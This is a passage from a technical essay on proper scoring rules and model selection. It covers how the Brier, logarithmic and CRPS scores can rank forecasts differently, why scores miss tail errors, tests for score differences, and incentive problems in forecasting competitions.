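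Proper scores can also disagree about rain forecasts, even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on 20% of the days when they say 20%, and so on. Suppose it rains on 10% of days overall. Anna can recognise half of all days as certain to stay dry, and says 0% on those and 20% on the rest. Ben can identify the 5% of days on which the chance of rain is 60%, and says 60% on those and 7.4% on the rest. Lower is better for both scores. Ben has the better Brier score (0.077 against 0.080), but Anna has the better logarithmic score (0.250 against 0.284).

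Patton also simulated daily stock returns with changing volatility and a long left tail, and compared two forecasts of the whole distribution. One was a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the last 100 days, and the other gave each of the last 100 returns a probability of 1/100. The normal distribution had the better CRPS over 10,000 days. The ranking reversed when the CRPS gave enough extra weight to low returns.

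Patton compared one-year inflation forecasts from professional forecasters and from a survey of American consumers over 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. The professionals were slightly better under squared error, but the consumers were better under losses that weighted errors at high inflation heavily enough. By contrast, when Patton compared two individual professionals, numbered 506 and 510 in the records, the same one was better under every loss he tried. Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance, because asking for "the mean" or "the distribution" is not enough.

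Model selection almost never meets these conditions. AIC exists because parameters have estimation error, and the candidates are usually misspecified too.

### Which errors cost most

Two wrong models can be easy to rank if they are wrong in the same way. In the running example, every candidate forecast is a normal distribution with variance 1, and only its mean can be wrong. The logarithmic score, the CRPS and the quadratic score all get worse as that mean moves away from the true one, so they rank any two such forecasts in the same order.

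*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) studies forecasts that miss by the same amount in opposite directions. The table gives the divergences when the true chance of rain is 10%.

| Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0207 | 0.0015 |
| 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0109 | 0.0019 |

The Brier score treats the two errors as equal. Machete proves that, when the error is smaller than the probability of the rarer outcome, the logarithmic score always favours the more uncertain forecast, the one closer to 50%, and the spherical score favours the less uncertain one. The logarithmic score can even rank a larger error ahead of a smaller one. A forecast of 6% misses by four points and the 15% forecast misses by five, but the 6% forecast has the worse divergence, at 0.0119.

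Machete extends the comparison to densities. Under some symmetry conditions on the errors, the quadratic score and the CRPS give opposite errors the same score, while the logarithmic score again favours the forecast with more uncertainty and the spherical score the one with less.

Proper scores disagree more when the forecasts have different kinds of error. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right spread but is centred on 0.6, and another has the right centre but a standard deviation of only 0.6. The logarithmic divergence is 0.18 for the off-centre forecast and 0.38 for the narrow one, while the CRPS divergences are 0.100 and 0.028, so the two scores rank the forecasts in opposite orders. The logarithmic score penalises the narrow forecast heavily when an outcome falls two standard deviations from the mean, whereas the CRPS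 penalty is roughly the distance by which the forecast missed.

Proper scores can also disagree when models make small errors on different events. For example, one model might say 53% for events with a true chance of 50% and be right about events with a chance of 1%, while another is right about the 50% events but says 2% for the 1% events. If both kinds of event are equally common, the Brier score favours the second model, because its error adds 0.0001 to the divergence per affected event and the first model's adds 0.0009. The logarithmic score favours the first model, whose error adds 0.0018, compared with 0.0031 for the second.

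Machete suggests choosing a score according to which error would do more harm. In his examples, the logarithmic score suits forecasts of drought in Britain, because underestimating the risk could leave water companies unprepared. The spherical score suits inflation forecasts, because overestimating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying. The drought example is convincing, but the inflation one is less so. Panic would result from publishing the forecast, so it is better to consider that harm when deciding what to publish than to choose models that understate the risk.

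### Fitting a model with the score that will judge it

The best-fitting version of a misspecified model can also differ from one score to another. In Patton's example, the outcome is the square of a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The predictor is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. Squared error gives a line with intercept 0 and slope 2. Two other losses, both also minimised by the mean, give slopes of 1 and 4, because the first puts more weight on low values and the second on high values. If the true relationship were a straight line, all three would recover it.

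It seems to follow that we should fit a model using the score we will later judge it by. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, tested this on simulated financial returns. They fitted a model with normal errors and changing volatility using each of six proper scores, then judged each fit by all six on 5,000 new observations. Four of the scores each concentrate on one tail. For example, the score for the lowest 10% of returns is the log density if the return falls in that region, and otherwise the log of the total probability the model gives to returns outside it.

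When the model was correct, the choice of score for fitting made almost no difference. When the true returns had much heavier tails than the model allowed, each fit did best on the score used to produce it. The fit for the lowest 10% of returns scored 0.520 on that region, against 0.568 for the ordinary maximum likelihood fit (lower is better), but its overall logarithmic score was much worse, at 2.752 against 2.335. With tails only slightly heavier than normal, the gain in the lower tail shrank to 0.001.

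When Martin and colleagues fixed the model's mean at zero, the advantage disappeared. The fit for the lowest 10% scored 0.565 on its own region, no better than the 0.564 from a fit designed for the *highest* 10%. A normal distribution centred on zero can put more probability into the lower tail only by putting more into the upper tail as well, so the two fits are nearly the same. Martin and colleagues say that a model has to be "compatible" with the true process before the choice of score can help.

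On daily returns of the S&P 500 index from 2006 to 2020, most models ranked first or second under the score used to fit them. But when several simple models were combined and the true process was close to what the combination could represent, fitting by the logarithmic score, which is maximum likelihood, gave the best results under all six scores. If a model is nearly right, the efficiency of maximum likelihood matters more than fitting with the same score used for evaluation.

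Two studies from 2026 looked at the same question with neural networks. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) first shows how rankings can flip. Five synthetic models predict a sine curve, each with a single value at every point. The *β*-energy score for such forecasts is the distance between prediction and outcome, raised to the power *β* and then averaged. Model A is 0.1 too high everywhere. Model B is exact except on one fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2.

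At *β* = 0.2, model B ranks first and A second. At *β* = 1.07, A is first and B second, and at *β* = 2, B falls to fourth of five. The average penalty is 0.1^*β* for model A and 2^*β*/15 for model B, so A overtakes B at about *β* = 0.9. At *β* = 2 the score is just the squared error of the mean and is no longer strictly proper, so B's fall to fourth is weaker evidence about strictly proper scores than the change at 0.9.

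Landsgesell and colleagues then fine-tuned TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with different scores as the training objective. The version trained with *β* = 0.5 was among the best for every *β* used in the evaluation, while versions trained with larger values often did worse than other versions on the score they were trained on. The researchers suggest that the objective interacts with the amount of training and the model's capacity, but their experiments don't separate these causes.

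Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events. Each version was rewarded with a different proper score, and the training was otherwise the same. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a ceasefire would be signed by a certain date, and kept 965 for testing. Two of the scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from the weighted form above. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts it near 50%. The table shows the results on the test questions. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. Higher is better only in the last column.

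| Score used in training | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

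In the first run, only the logarithmic and Brier versions won under their own scores. The Brier version's lead was tiny, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times, the log-trained model had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 to 0.1662. The Beta(8,8) version came last of the five trained models under the Beta(8,8) score in the first run.

The models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. Over the repeated runs, according to a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained models used more information relevant to the outcome, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. The choice of score therefore seems to affect what a model learns, but models don't reliably do better on the score they were trained on.

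### Why scores cannot see the tails

Proper scores can fail to reveal some errors. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, and a forecast mixes 99.9% of that distribution with 0.1% of a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The forecast gives an outcome above 10 a chance of about 3 in 100,000, although the true chance is less than 1 in 10²³. But the forecast's density is never less than 99.9% of the true density, so its logarithmic score is worse by at most 0.001 per observation. Over 100 observations, that adds at most 0.2 points to AIC, a tenth of the penalty for one parameter.

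*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that the problem affects every proper score. Extreme value theory describes a tail by quantities such as the extreme value index, which measures how slowly the tail falls off. Mixing even a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution into a forecast gives the forecast the heavier tail's index but barely changes its expected score.

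A short calculation shows why. Let *Q* be the truth, *R* a distribution with a heavier tail, and *P* a mixture that contains a share *λ* of *R* and 1 − *λ* of *Q*. If *P* were the truth, propriety says that *Q* could not score better than *P*. Writing out both expected scores as weighted averages over *Q* and *R*, and rearranging, gives

$$d(P,Q)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,d(Q,R).$$

If *d*(*Q*, *R*) is finite, we can make the divergence of *P* as small as we like by reducing *λ*, but *P* still has the wrong tail for every *λ* > 0.

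The opposite mistake, forecasting a tail that is too light, can be much easier to notice. If the truth is the mixture with the Cauchy distribution and the forecast is the plain normal distribution, the expected logarithmic score is infinite. But it can also go unnoticed if the forecast tail differs from the true one only beyond a level that outcomes almost never reach.

One response is to give extreme outcomes more weight, but grading forecasts only on the days when something extreme happened makes the score improper. If we grade rain forecasts only on wet days, the best forecast is always a 100% chance of rain. A weighted score stays proper if the weights apply to the thresholds instead of the days. The weighted CRPS in Patton's stock market example multiplies the squared error at each threshold *x* by a fixed weight, so it is proper. The tail scores that Martin and colleagues used are also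 proper.

Weighted scores help if the concern is a specific range, such as rainfall above 50 millimetres, but they don't remove the blind spot, because the inequality above holds for them too. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using a collection of scores doesn't remove it either. They propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes above a high threshold occurred as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the amounts by which they exceeded the threshold followed the forecast distribution.

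Both checks are necessary, because a forecast that gives every extreme outcome ten times its true probability can describe the sizes of the excesses perfectly and still be wrong about how often they occur. In one example, a forecaster gets the overall frequency right but assigns the large risks to the wrong occasions. The extremes are then far larger than the forecasts for those occasions implied, so the check on sizes fails. The formal definition concerns thresholds that rise without limit, which no data set can reach, so in practice the checks apply only up to the highest threshold with enough observations above it.

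### Scores for a purpose, and scores in parts

If we know how people will use the forecasts, we can build the score from their costs. Suppose the users of the rain forecast have protection costs spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.20. With a true chance of 10%, relying on the 1% model costs them an extra 0.008 a day on average, and relying on the 25% model costs them an extra 0.033. The 1% model is therefore better for these users, and the 25% model's 144-point lead on AIC is irrelevant. Users whose costs all lie between 0.02 and 0.08 should always protect, which they would do if they followed the 25% model but not the 1% model.

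Like the score from the umbrella decision, a score built from a narrow range of costs is proper but not strictly proper. It is therefore a poor choice for fitting a model, and it stops being useful if the users' costs change. A reasonable compromise is to give every cost a positive weight, with the highest weights in the range that matters to the users.

Another option is to report the parts of a score separately. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the event. Suppose it rains on 100 of 1,000 days. A forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 80 are wet, and 5% on the other 800, of which 20 are wet. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the observed frequencies of 40% and 2.5%, here 0.0085. Discrimination is the average squared difference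 between those observed frequencies and the overall 10%, here 0.0225. The uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.0085 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.076. If the forecaster replaced 60% with 40% and 5% with 2.5%, the score would fall to 0.0675.

Separating calibration from discrimination is useful because calibration is often easy to repair. In the opening example, the 1% and 25% models both have zero discrimination. Past data would show that it rains on about 10% of such days, and correcting either model would change its forecast to about 10%, so the scores would no longer rank the two models differently. But different scores would still rank Anna and Ben, the two calibrated forecasters, in opposite orders, because they differ in what they know.

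Landsgesell and colleagues mention a similar decomposition for the CRPS. A single score can hide differences in calibration and discrimination, as the table of language models shows. In the first run, the log-trained model was better calibrated and the Brier-trained one discriminated better. Over three runs, average discrimination was identical, at 0.7395, but the log-trained models were still better calibrated.

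### What AIC takes from the logarithmic score

AIC estimates an expected logarithmic score, so it favours the same kinds of model as that score does. It tends to choose a model that is too uncertain over one that is equally overconfident, and it gives heavy weight to errors about rare events. It would usually choose the off-centre forecast over the narrow one above, even for a user who cares about the size of the typical miss. The penalty of 2 per parameter does not affect these preferences.

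AIC differences between misspecified models grow in proportion to the number of observations, so they are often in the hundreds in a big data set. Such a difference is strong evidence about which model has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it doesn't indicate whether another proper score would rank the models the same way. A simple check is to compute cross-validated scores under two or three proper scores, including one that resembles the actual use. The choice of score doesn't matter much if they agree, but if they disagree, the decision depends on what the model is for.

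### Closest to the truth

Sober describes the choice between two fitted models as a judgement about which is closer to the truth. The 1% and 25% models show that this judgement requires a stated measure of closeness. The philosopher Olav Vassend argues that scientists comparing hypotheses they know to be false should explicitly choose a measure of closeness to the truth that suits their inquiry, then use a method of inference that matches it. AIC would be the right method when that measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

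Analysts could pick whichever measure favours their preferred model. Announcing the loss function in advance, as Patton advises, mostly addresses this problem. One could go further and argue that a single measure is correct, and the logarithmic score has the best claim. Its ranking of models does not depend on units, and it uses only the probability each model gave to what happened.

Proper scores can also disagree about whether ruling out a wrong answer improves a forecast. Suppose a doctor gives three possible causes of an illness probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the first is the true cause. A test rules out one of the wrong causes, and the doctor scales up the other two probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4. The doctor has learned something true and now gives the true cause a higher probability. The logarithmic score improves from 1.95 to 1.39, but Brier's original score, summed over all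 the causes, gets worse, from 1.10 to 1.13. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis have used cases like this to argue that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy.

A defender of the Brier score can reply that the doctor now puts 75% on a single wrong cause and may treat the patient for it with more confidence than before. Because the score is proper, the test could also be expected to improve it, by the doctor's own probabilities. The example shows that the Brier score penalises concentrated error, which is reasonable if someone is about to act on the most probable cause. The example is a stronger objection to the score if the aim is only to find out which cause is true.

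Any score can fail to favour a model whose structure is much closer to reality. Copernicus was right to put the sun at the centre, but he kept circular motions, and his system predicted the positions of the planets no more accurately overall than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. A score computed from those positions would have given little reason to prefer Copernicus, because a score only measures the accuracy of forecasts for the quantities we include. In 1610 Galileo observed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as it must if it circles the sun and as it could not in Ptolemy's system. If the forecasts include these phases, the logarithmic and Brier scores both favour Copernicus.

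## Short test sets, many candidates and changing conditions

With a proper scoring rule, the true distribution has the best expected score, but users have to choose between models using observed scores, which depend on the outcomes that happened to occur. Agreeing on a proper rule therefore doesn't prevent mistakes that come from having too little data, comparing too many models, or applying a model to new conditions.

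### Noise in a score difference

If the true chance of rain is 70% every day, a 70% forecast has an expected Brier score 0.01 better per day than a 60% forecast. The 70% forecast scores 0.07 better on a wet day and 0.13 worse on a dry one. Over 30 days, the 60% forecast gets the better average score if at least 11 days are dry, which happens 27% of the time. Over 100 days, it still gets the better average score 12% of the time.

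The daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.092, so its mean over *n* independent days has a standard error of 0.092/√*n*. After 100 days the standard error is 0.009, almost as large as the true difference. A standard 5% test would need about 660 days to detect the difference 80% of the time. Holding back more data for testing reduces this noise but leaves less data for fitting the models.

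Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, recommend calculating a confidence interval for the expected score difference and expressing no preference if the interval includes zero. In the rain example, a typical 95% interval after 100 days runs from −0.008 to 0.028, so it doesn't justify a preference. This advice is particularly useful for earthquakes because most regions have none in a given period and a few events can decide the ranking.

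### The Diebold-Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the most popular test of a score difference in 1995. If *D̄* is the average difference over *n* forecasts, the test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar D}{\hat\sigma},$$

where *σ̂*² estimates the long-run variance. This is the variance of a single difference plus an allowance for correlation between differences at nearby times. The test calls a difference significant at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the rain example, an average difference of exactly 0.01 over 100 days gives a DM of 1.09.

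The threshold of 1.96 assumes that *D̄* is approximately normal and that *σ̂* is accurate, which may not be true in a short test set. *ForeComp* (2026), a paper on a software package for such tests, attributes most of this problem to poor estimates of the long-run variance. In its simulations, the usual version of the test often found differences that did not exist. "Fixed-smoothing" versions, whose thresholds allow for the error in *σ̂*, did so less often.

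A better variance estimate doesn't help if the score difference depends on a few rare events. The interval score for a 99% prediction interval is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside, 200 times the distance of the miss. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The correct 99% interval runs from −2.58 to 2.58, and a rival interval is 15% narrower. When the outcome falls inside both intervals, the narrower one scores better by 0.77. When it falls outside both, the narrower one scores worse by 76.5, which cancels its gains from 99 days inside both. A test set with few days outside both intervals will therefore tend to favour the narrower one.

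Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, measured this effect by simulating pairs of intervals with equal expected scores. A two-sided 5% test should favour the narrower interval in 2.5% of samples. With 99% intervals and 250 days, the Diebold-Mariano test favoured it in 12% of samples when outcomes were normal and 18.6% when they had heavier tails. Two standard small-sample corrections, including a fixed-smoothing one, changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Setting the test's thresholds by resampling the days kept the rate at or below 3.6%, except in the smallest heavy-tailed case, where it was 6.4%.

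Coelho concludes that the number of misses is the effective sample size. The Diebold-Mariano test favoured the narrower interval at more than twice the intended rate whenever the expected number of misses was below 25. On seven stock indices, Coelho compared six models' forecasts of the worst 2.5% of daily returns in windows of 250 days. When the test significantly favoured one of two models, the result contradicted the ranking on all the other days 18.4% of the time if the favoured model was the less cautious one, and 6.9% of the time if it was the more cautious one.

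The test has the opposite weakness on very large data sets, where even trivial differences are statistically significant. Significance is then a poor guide to whether the better model is worth the extra resources it needs.

### Testing after every observation

Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test every day until it gives a significant result will get false results far more than 5% of the time. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, propose a method that allows repeated testing. For a benchmark *A* and a challenger *B*, they calculate

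$$C_n=\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[S(A,y_i)-S(B,y_i)\bigr]\right),$$

which grows when the benchmark scores worse than the challenger. They choose the challenger if *C*ₙ rises above an upper limit, the benchmark if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise wait for another observation.

With the logarithmic score, *C*ₙ is the wealth of the gambler from the earlier betting example, who starts with one dollar and now bets according to the challenger's forecasts at the benchmark's odds. If the benchmark is the true distribution, the gambler's average wealth stays at one dollar, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches nine dollars is at most 1 in 9, however often we check. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value.

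If neither model is true, or the score is not logarithmic, *C*ₙ can average more than 1 even when the benchmark has the better expected score. Frazier and Poskitt therefore raise it to a power *ω* small enough to bring the average down to 1 or less. The largest safe power depends on the unknown true distribution, so in practice they average the results for powers of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 and suggest checking that different powers behave similarly. This check does not guarantee that a power is safe. With squared error, for example, *C*ₙ changes when the outcome is measured in centimetres instead of metres, so a power that is safe in one unit may be unsafe in another.

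Frazier and Poskitt simulated several comparisons 1,000 times each, with 1,000 observations per simulation. They fitted the models to the first half of the data. The sequential method used only the last 100 observations, while the Diebold-Mariano test used all 500 in the second half. The table shows how often each method chose the challenger. When the benchmark was better, the sequential method was designed to choose the challenger less than 11% of the time, and the Diebold-Mariano test less than 10%.

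| Benchmark and challenger | Score | Benchmark better: sequential | Benchmark better: Diebold-Mariano | Challenger better: sequential | Challenger better: Diebold-Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, autoregression of order 1 | Squared error | 1.0% | 0.3% | 95% | 81% |
| Random walk, autoregression of order 1 | Logarithmic | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weights, fitted weights for two forecasts | Squared error | 5.0% | 2.0% | 47% | 46% |
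| Two nearly identical time-series models | Squared error | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Two nearly identical time-series models | Logarithmic | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |

The clearest gain is in the first row, where the sequential method detected the better challenger more often with a fifth of the test data. The Diebold-Mariano test made far fewer false choices than the 10% it allows. Frazier and Poskitt take this as a sign that its assumptions failed, because it requires the score differences to behave the same way throughout the test period, and they may not when models have estimated parameters. They also count the 20% in the last row against the test, but the challenger in that simulation was slightly better because the benchmark had an unnecessary parameter, so choosing the challenger was hardly an error. The results support the sequential method as an alternative when data arrive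 gradually, but three types of comparison are too few to show that it is generally more powerful.

### Average scores and average ranks

Companies often need one forecasting method for thousands of products. They can average each model's scores over the products, or rank the models on each product and average the ranks. Averaging ranks stops products that sell in large quantities from dominating the result. However, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, found that it can favour the wrong model, even with 100,000 test sets.

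The simulated outcomes came from a standard normal distribution. One model forecast exactly that distribution, and the other forecast a normal distribution that was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Both were scored with the CRPS and with the quantile score. For a quantile at level *p*, the quantile score is the absolute error multiplied by 2(1 − *p*) if the outcome falls below the forecast quantile and by 2*p* if it falls above. Ranks run from 1 (better) to 2, so choosing by average rank selects the true model only if that model's average is below 1.5.

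| Points in each test set | True model's average rank: CRPS | True model's average rank: 90% quantile | True model's average rank: 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| 28 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.37 |

The true model had the better average score in every case. With four points in each test set and the 99% quantile, it scored 0.05 on average and the narrow model scored 0.06, but the narrow model had a much better average rank (1.09 against 1.91). With 100 points in each test set, the true model also had the better average rank.

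The cause is the same as for the intervals. The true 99% quantile is 2.33, and the narrow model puts it at 1.98. The narrow model scores better by 0.007 when the outcome is below 1.98, but worse by 0.69, or 99 times as much, when the outcome is above 2.33. In 91% of test sets, all four outcomes are below 1.98 and the narrow model ranks first. An average rank reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, so it misses the few large losses. The median score and the win rate (the share of test sets on which a model comes first) have the same flaw. Longer test sets help because more of them include a large loss, whereas adding more test sets of the same length only makes the estimate of how often the narrow model wins more precise.

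The quantile score is proper, but not strictly proper for the whole distribution, because it uses only one quantile. A normal forecast with mean 1.16 and standard deviation 0.5 has about the same 99% quantile as the true model, 2.33, so the two would always get almost the same score, even though the forecast is badly wrong almost everywhere else.

Corani and colleagues then compared the Poisson and negative binomial models on 30,490 daily retail sales series from the M5 forecasting competition. The negative binomial suits occasional spikes in demand better because it allows the variance to exceed the mean. For the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson model had the better average rank with short test sets, and the negative binomial had the better one with longer test sets. For the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson model had the better average rank at every length up to the maximum of 28 days. The negative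 binomial had the better average score for both quantiles at every length. Results were similar on two collections of monthly demand series, although their test sets of 6 and 12 months were too short for the average rank to switch to the negative binomial.

With real data, nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Corani and colleagues assume it is the negative binomial, because earlier research on this kind of demand supports it and the ranks moved towards it as the test sets grew. Their simulation is stronger evidence against average ranks, because there the truth is known. On the 75% and 83.5% quantiles, both methods favoured the Poisson model, so the retail data are another case where the best model depends on the score.

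To average scores over products with different sales volumes, Corani and colleagues divided each product's score by a scaling factor calculated from past data. They tried three factors, and the choice never changed which model had the better average score.

### Skill scores and different sets of events

Dividing a proper score by a scaling factor calculated from past data keeps it proper, because the factor is fixed before the forecast is made. Skill scores may not be proper because their divisor depends on the outcomes being forecast, which is why Gneiting and Raftery warn about them.

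Suppose the reference forecast for rain is 10% and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The skill score for a single day is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry. An error on a dry day therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal error on a wet day, and the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting 0.5%. The incentive to misreport fades when the skill score is calculated over many days, because a single outcome then barely changes the reference's average score.

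If two models forecast the same events, dividing both average scores by the same reference score doesn't change which is better. But averaging such ratios over many short test sets can favor the wrong model. In Corani and colleagues' simulation with four points and the 99% quantile, the geometric mean of the ratios of the narrow model's score to the true model's was 0.93, so this method also chose the wrong model.

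Serafini and colleagues found a similar fault in the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to evaluate earthquake forecasts for Italy. Forecasters bet on whether an earthquake will occur in each region, and the winners share the pool in proportion to their stakes. Suppose the true probability is 10% and three forecasters say 10%, 2% and 12%. If each divides a stake of 1 between the two outcomes according to their forecast, the 12% forecaster gains 0.011 on average, twice as much as the 10% forecaster, who is right. This happens because the 2% forecaster stakes so little on an earthquake that bets on one pay better than fair odds, and the 12% forecaster stakes the most on them.

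Comparing raw scores from different sets of events can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has an average Brier score of 0.06 on easy questions and 0.26 on hard ones, and another has 0.05 and 0.25. The second model is better on both kinds. But if the first answers 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and the second answers 10 easy and 90 hard, their overall averages are 0.08 and 0.23. Comparing them only on the questions that both answered would avoid this, but may leave too little data. Serafini and colleagues mention this difficulty with a Californian earthquake experiment, where some forecasters gave no forecasts for some regions.

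The same mistake is easy to make with AIC, because statistical software often drops any observation that lacks a value for one of the model's predictors. In the running example, each observation adds about 2.8 to AIC on average, even for the true distribution. A model that loses five of the 100 observations this way therefore gets an AIC about 14 points lower without forecasting any better.

### The best of many candidates

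If 20 models forecast equally well and their observed scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the best observed score will overstate that model's performance by 1.87 standard errors on average. The figure is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Each model's score may be an unbiased estimate on its own, but the best score is biased because choosing it favours models whose errors happened to improve their scores.

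McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation to these figures to judge whether a winning model is really better. They estimate the spread of the candidates' cross-validated logarithmic scores and multiply it by the approximate figure for the number of models, which is 1.96 for 20 models in their cautious version of the formula. If the best model's lead over a baseline is smaller than this product, they treat the models as practically equivalent. The calculation takes almost no computing time, but it assumes independent errors. Models that share most of their predictors make similar errors, so the true bias is usually smaller than the calculated one.

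Information criteria have the same bias. Suppose we compare the free-mean model with 20 alternatives that each add one predictor unrelated to the outcome and to the other predictors. A single such alternative has a lower AIC than the free-mean model in 16% of samples, and at least one of the 20 does in 97%. On average, the best of the 20 has an AIC 2.9 points lower than the free-mean model, but its doubled logarithmic score on 100 new observations is 4.9 points worse. We would therefore expect the top model in a long AIC table to lead the free-mean model by two or three points even if none of the added predictors were useful.

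Saumard and Navarro (2018), in *Finite sample improvement of Akaike's Information Criterion*, argue that the penalty should grow with the number of candidates. They estimate a level that the optimism will rarely exceed for any model on the list, rather than the average optimism of each model. In the example with 20 predictors, the penalty for each predictor would have to rise from 2 to about 6.9 to keep the chance of adding any useless one at 16%. When they tested their method on choosing the number of bars in a histogram, it clearly beat AIC, and it beat AICc in small and medium samples.

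Selection can exaggerate a model's accuracy without doing much harm to its forecasts. The loss of 4.9 points above is only 0.025 per observation in logarithmic score. McLatchie and Vehtari also found, in a simulation with up to 100 candidates, that the chosen model predicted almost as well as the best available one, although its cross-validated score was far too favourable. The harm is greater when an analyst adds predictors one at a time, because each step favours predictors that scored well by chance and the errors accumulate.

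The simplest remedy is to score the chosen model on a test set that played no part in the choice. This gives an unbiased estimate only once, because an analyst who then goes back to try another model is selecting on the test set too. If there are too few data to set some aside, nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection procedure inside each fold, so the held-out data never influence the choice of model, though this can take a lot of computing time.

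Another remedy is to average the models' forecasts instead of choosing one. A common method weights each model in proportion to exp(−AIC/2). Models with AIC values of 100, 101 and 102 would get weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so a one-point lead due to chance doesn't exclude the other models. McLatchie and Vehtari note that weights of this type can work poorly when none of the models is true. They mention a more robust alternative called stacking, which uses the weights that give the combined forecast the best cross-validated performance.

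### Prizes for the top score

Selecting only the best score also changes forecasters' incentives. Suppose two people forecast one event, and the better Brier score wins a prize. One believes the chance is 80%, and the other believes and reports 90%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. The false report worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples their chance of winning.

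The winner of a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the prize positions.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty need not be the best strategy even for the best forecaster, however many events a contest has, though many organisers assume otherwise. Suppose a contest has 20 events, each with a true chance of either 30% or 70%. One forecaster knows which chance applies to each event, and their only rival says 50% every time. The informed forecaster wins 83% of the time by reporting honestly, counting a tie as half a win, and 92% of the time by reporting 40% and 60% instead. The hedged reports have a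 worse expected score, but the score varies less, so the informed forecaster is less likely to lose by bad luck. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be approximately honest if each is sufficiently unsure about how good the other is and how the events will turn out.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each starts with a 50% chance, which rises or falls by half the difference between their Brier scores. The forecaster who believes the event has an 80% chance now expects a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 95%. A single lottery gives the more accurate forecaster little advantage,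 so Witkowski and colleagues hold one for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

### When new data differ from old data

Even a large test set and an honest comparison don't protect against a change in conditions. AIC, cross-validation and randomly chosen test sets all assume that new data will resemble the old. In *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002), Forster therefore limits Akaike's explanation for the success of AIC to "interpolative predictive accuracy".

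In the running example, suppose the true mean is 0.3 while we collect the data and then drops to 0. AIC favours the free-mean model by 8 points on average, and a test set drawn from the same period would also tend to favour it. But on 100 observations collected after the change, the free-mean model's expected sum of squared errors is 110, compared with 100 for the zero-mean model.

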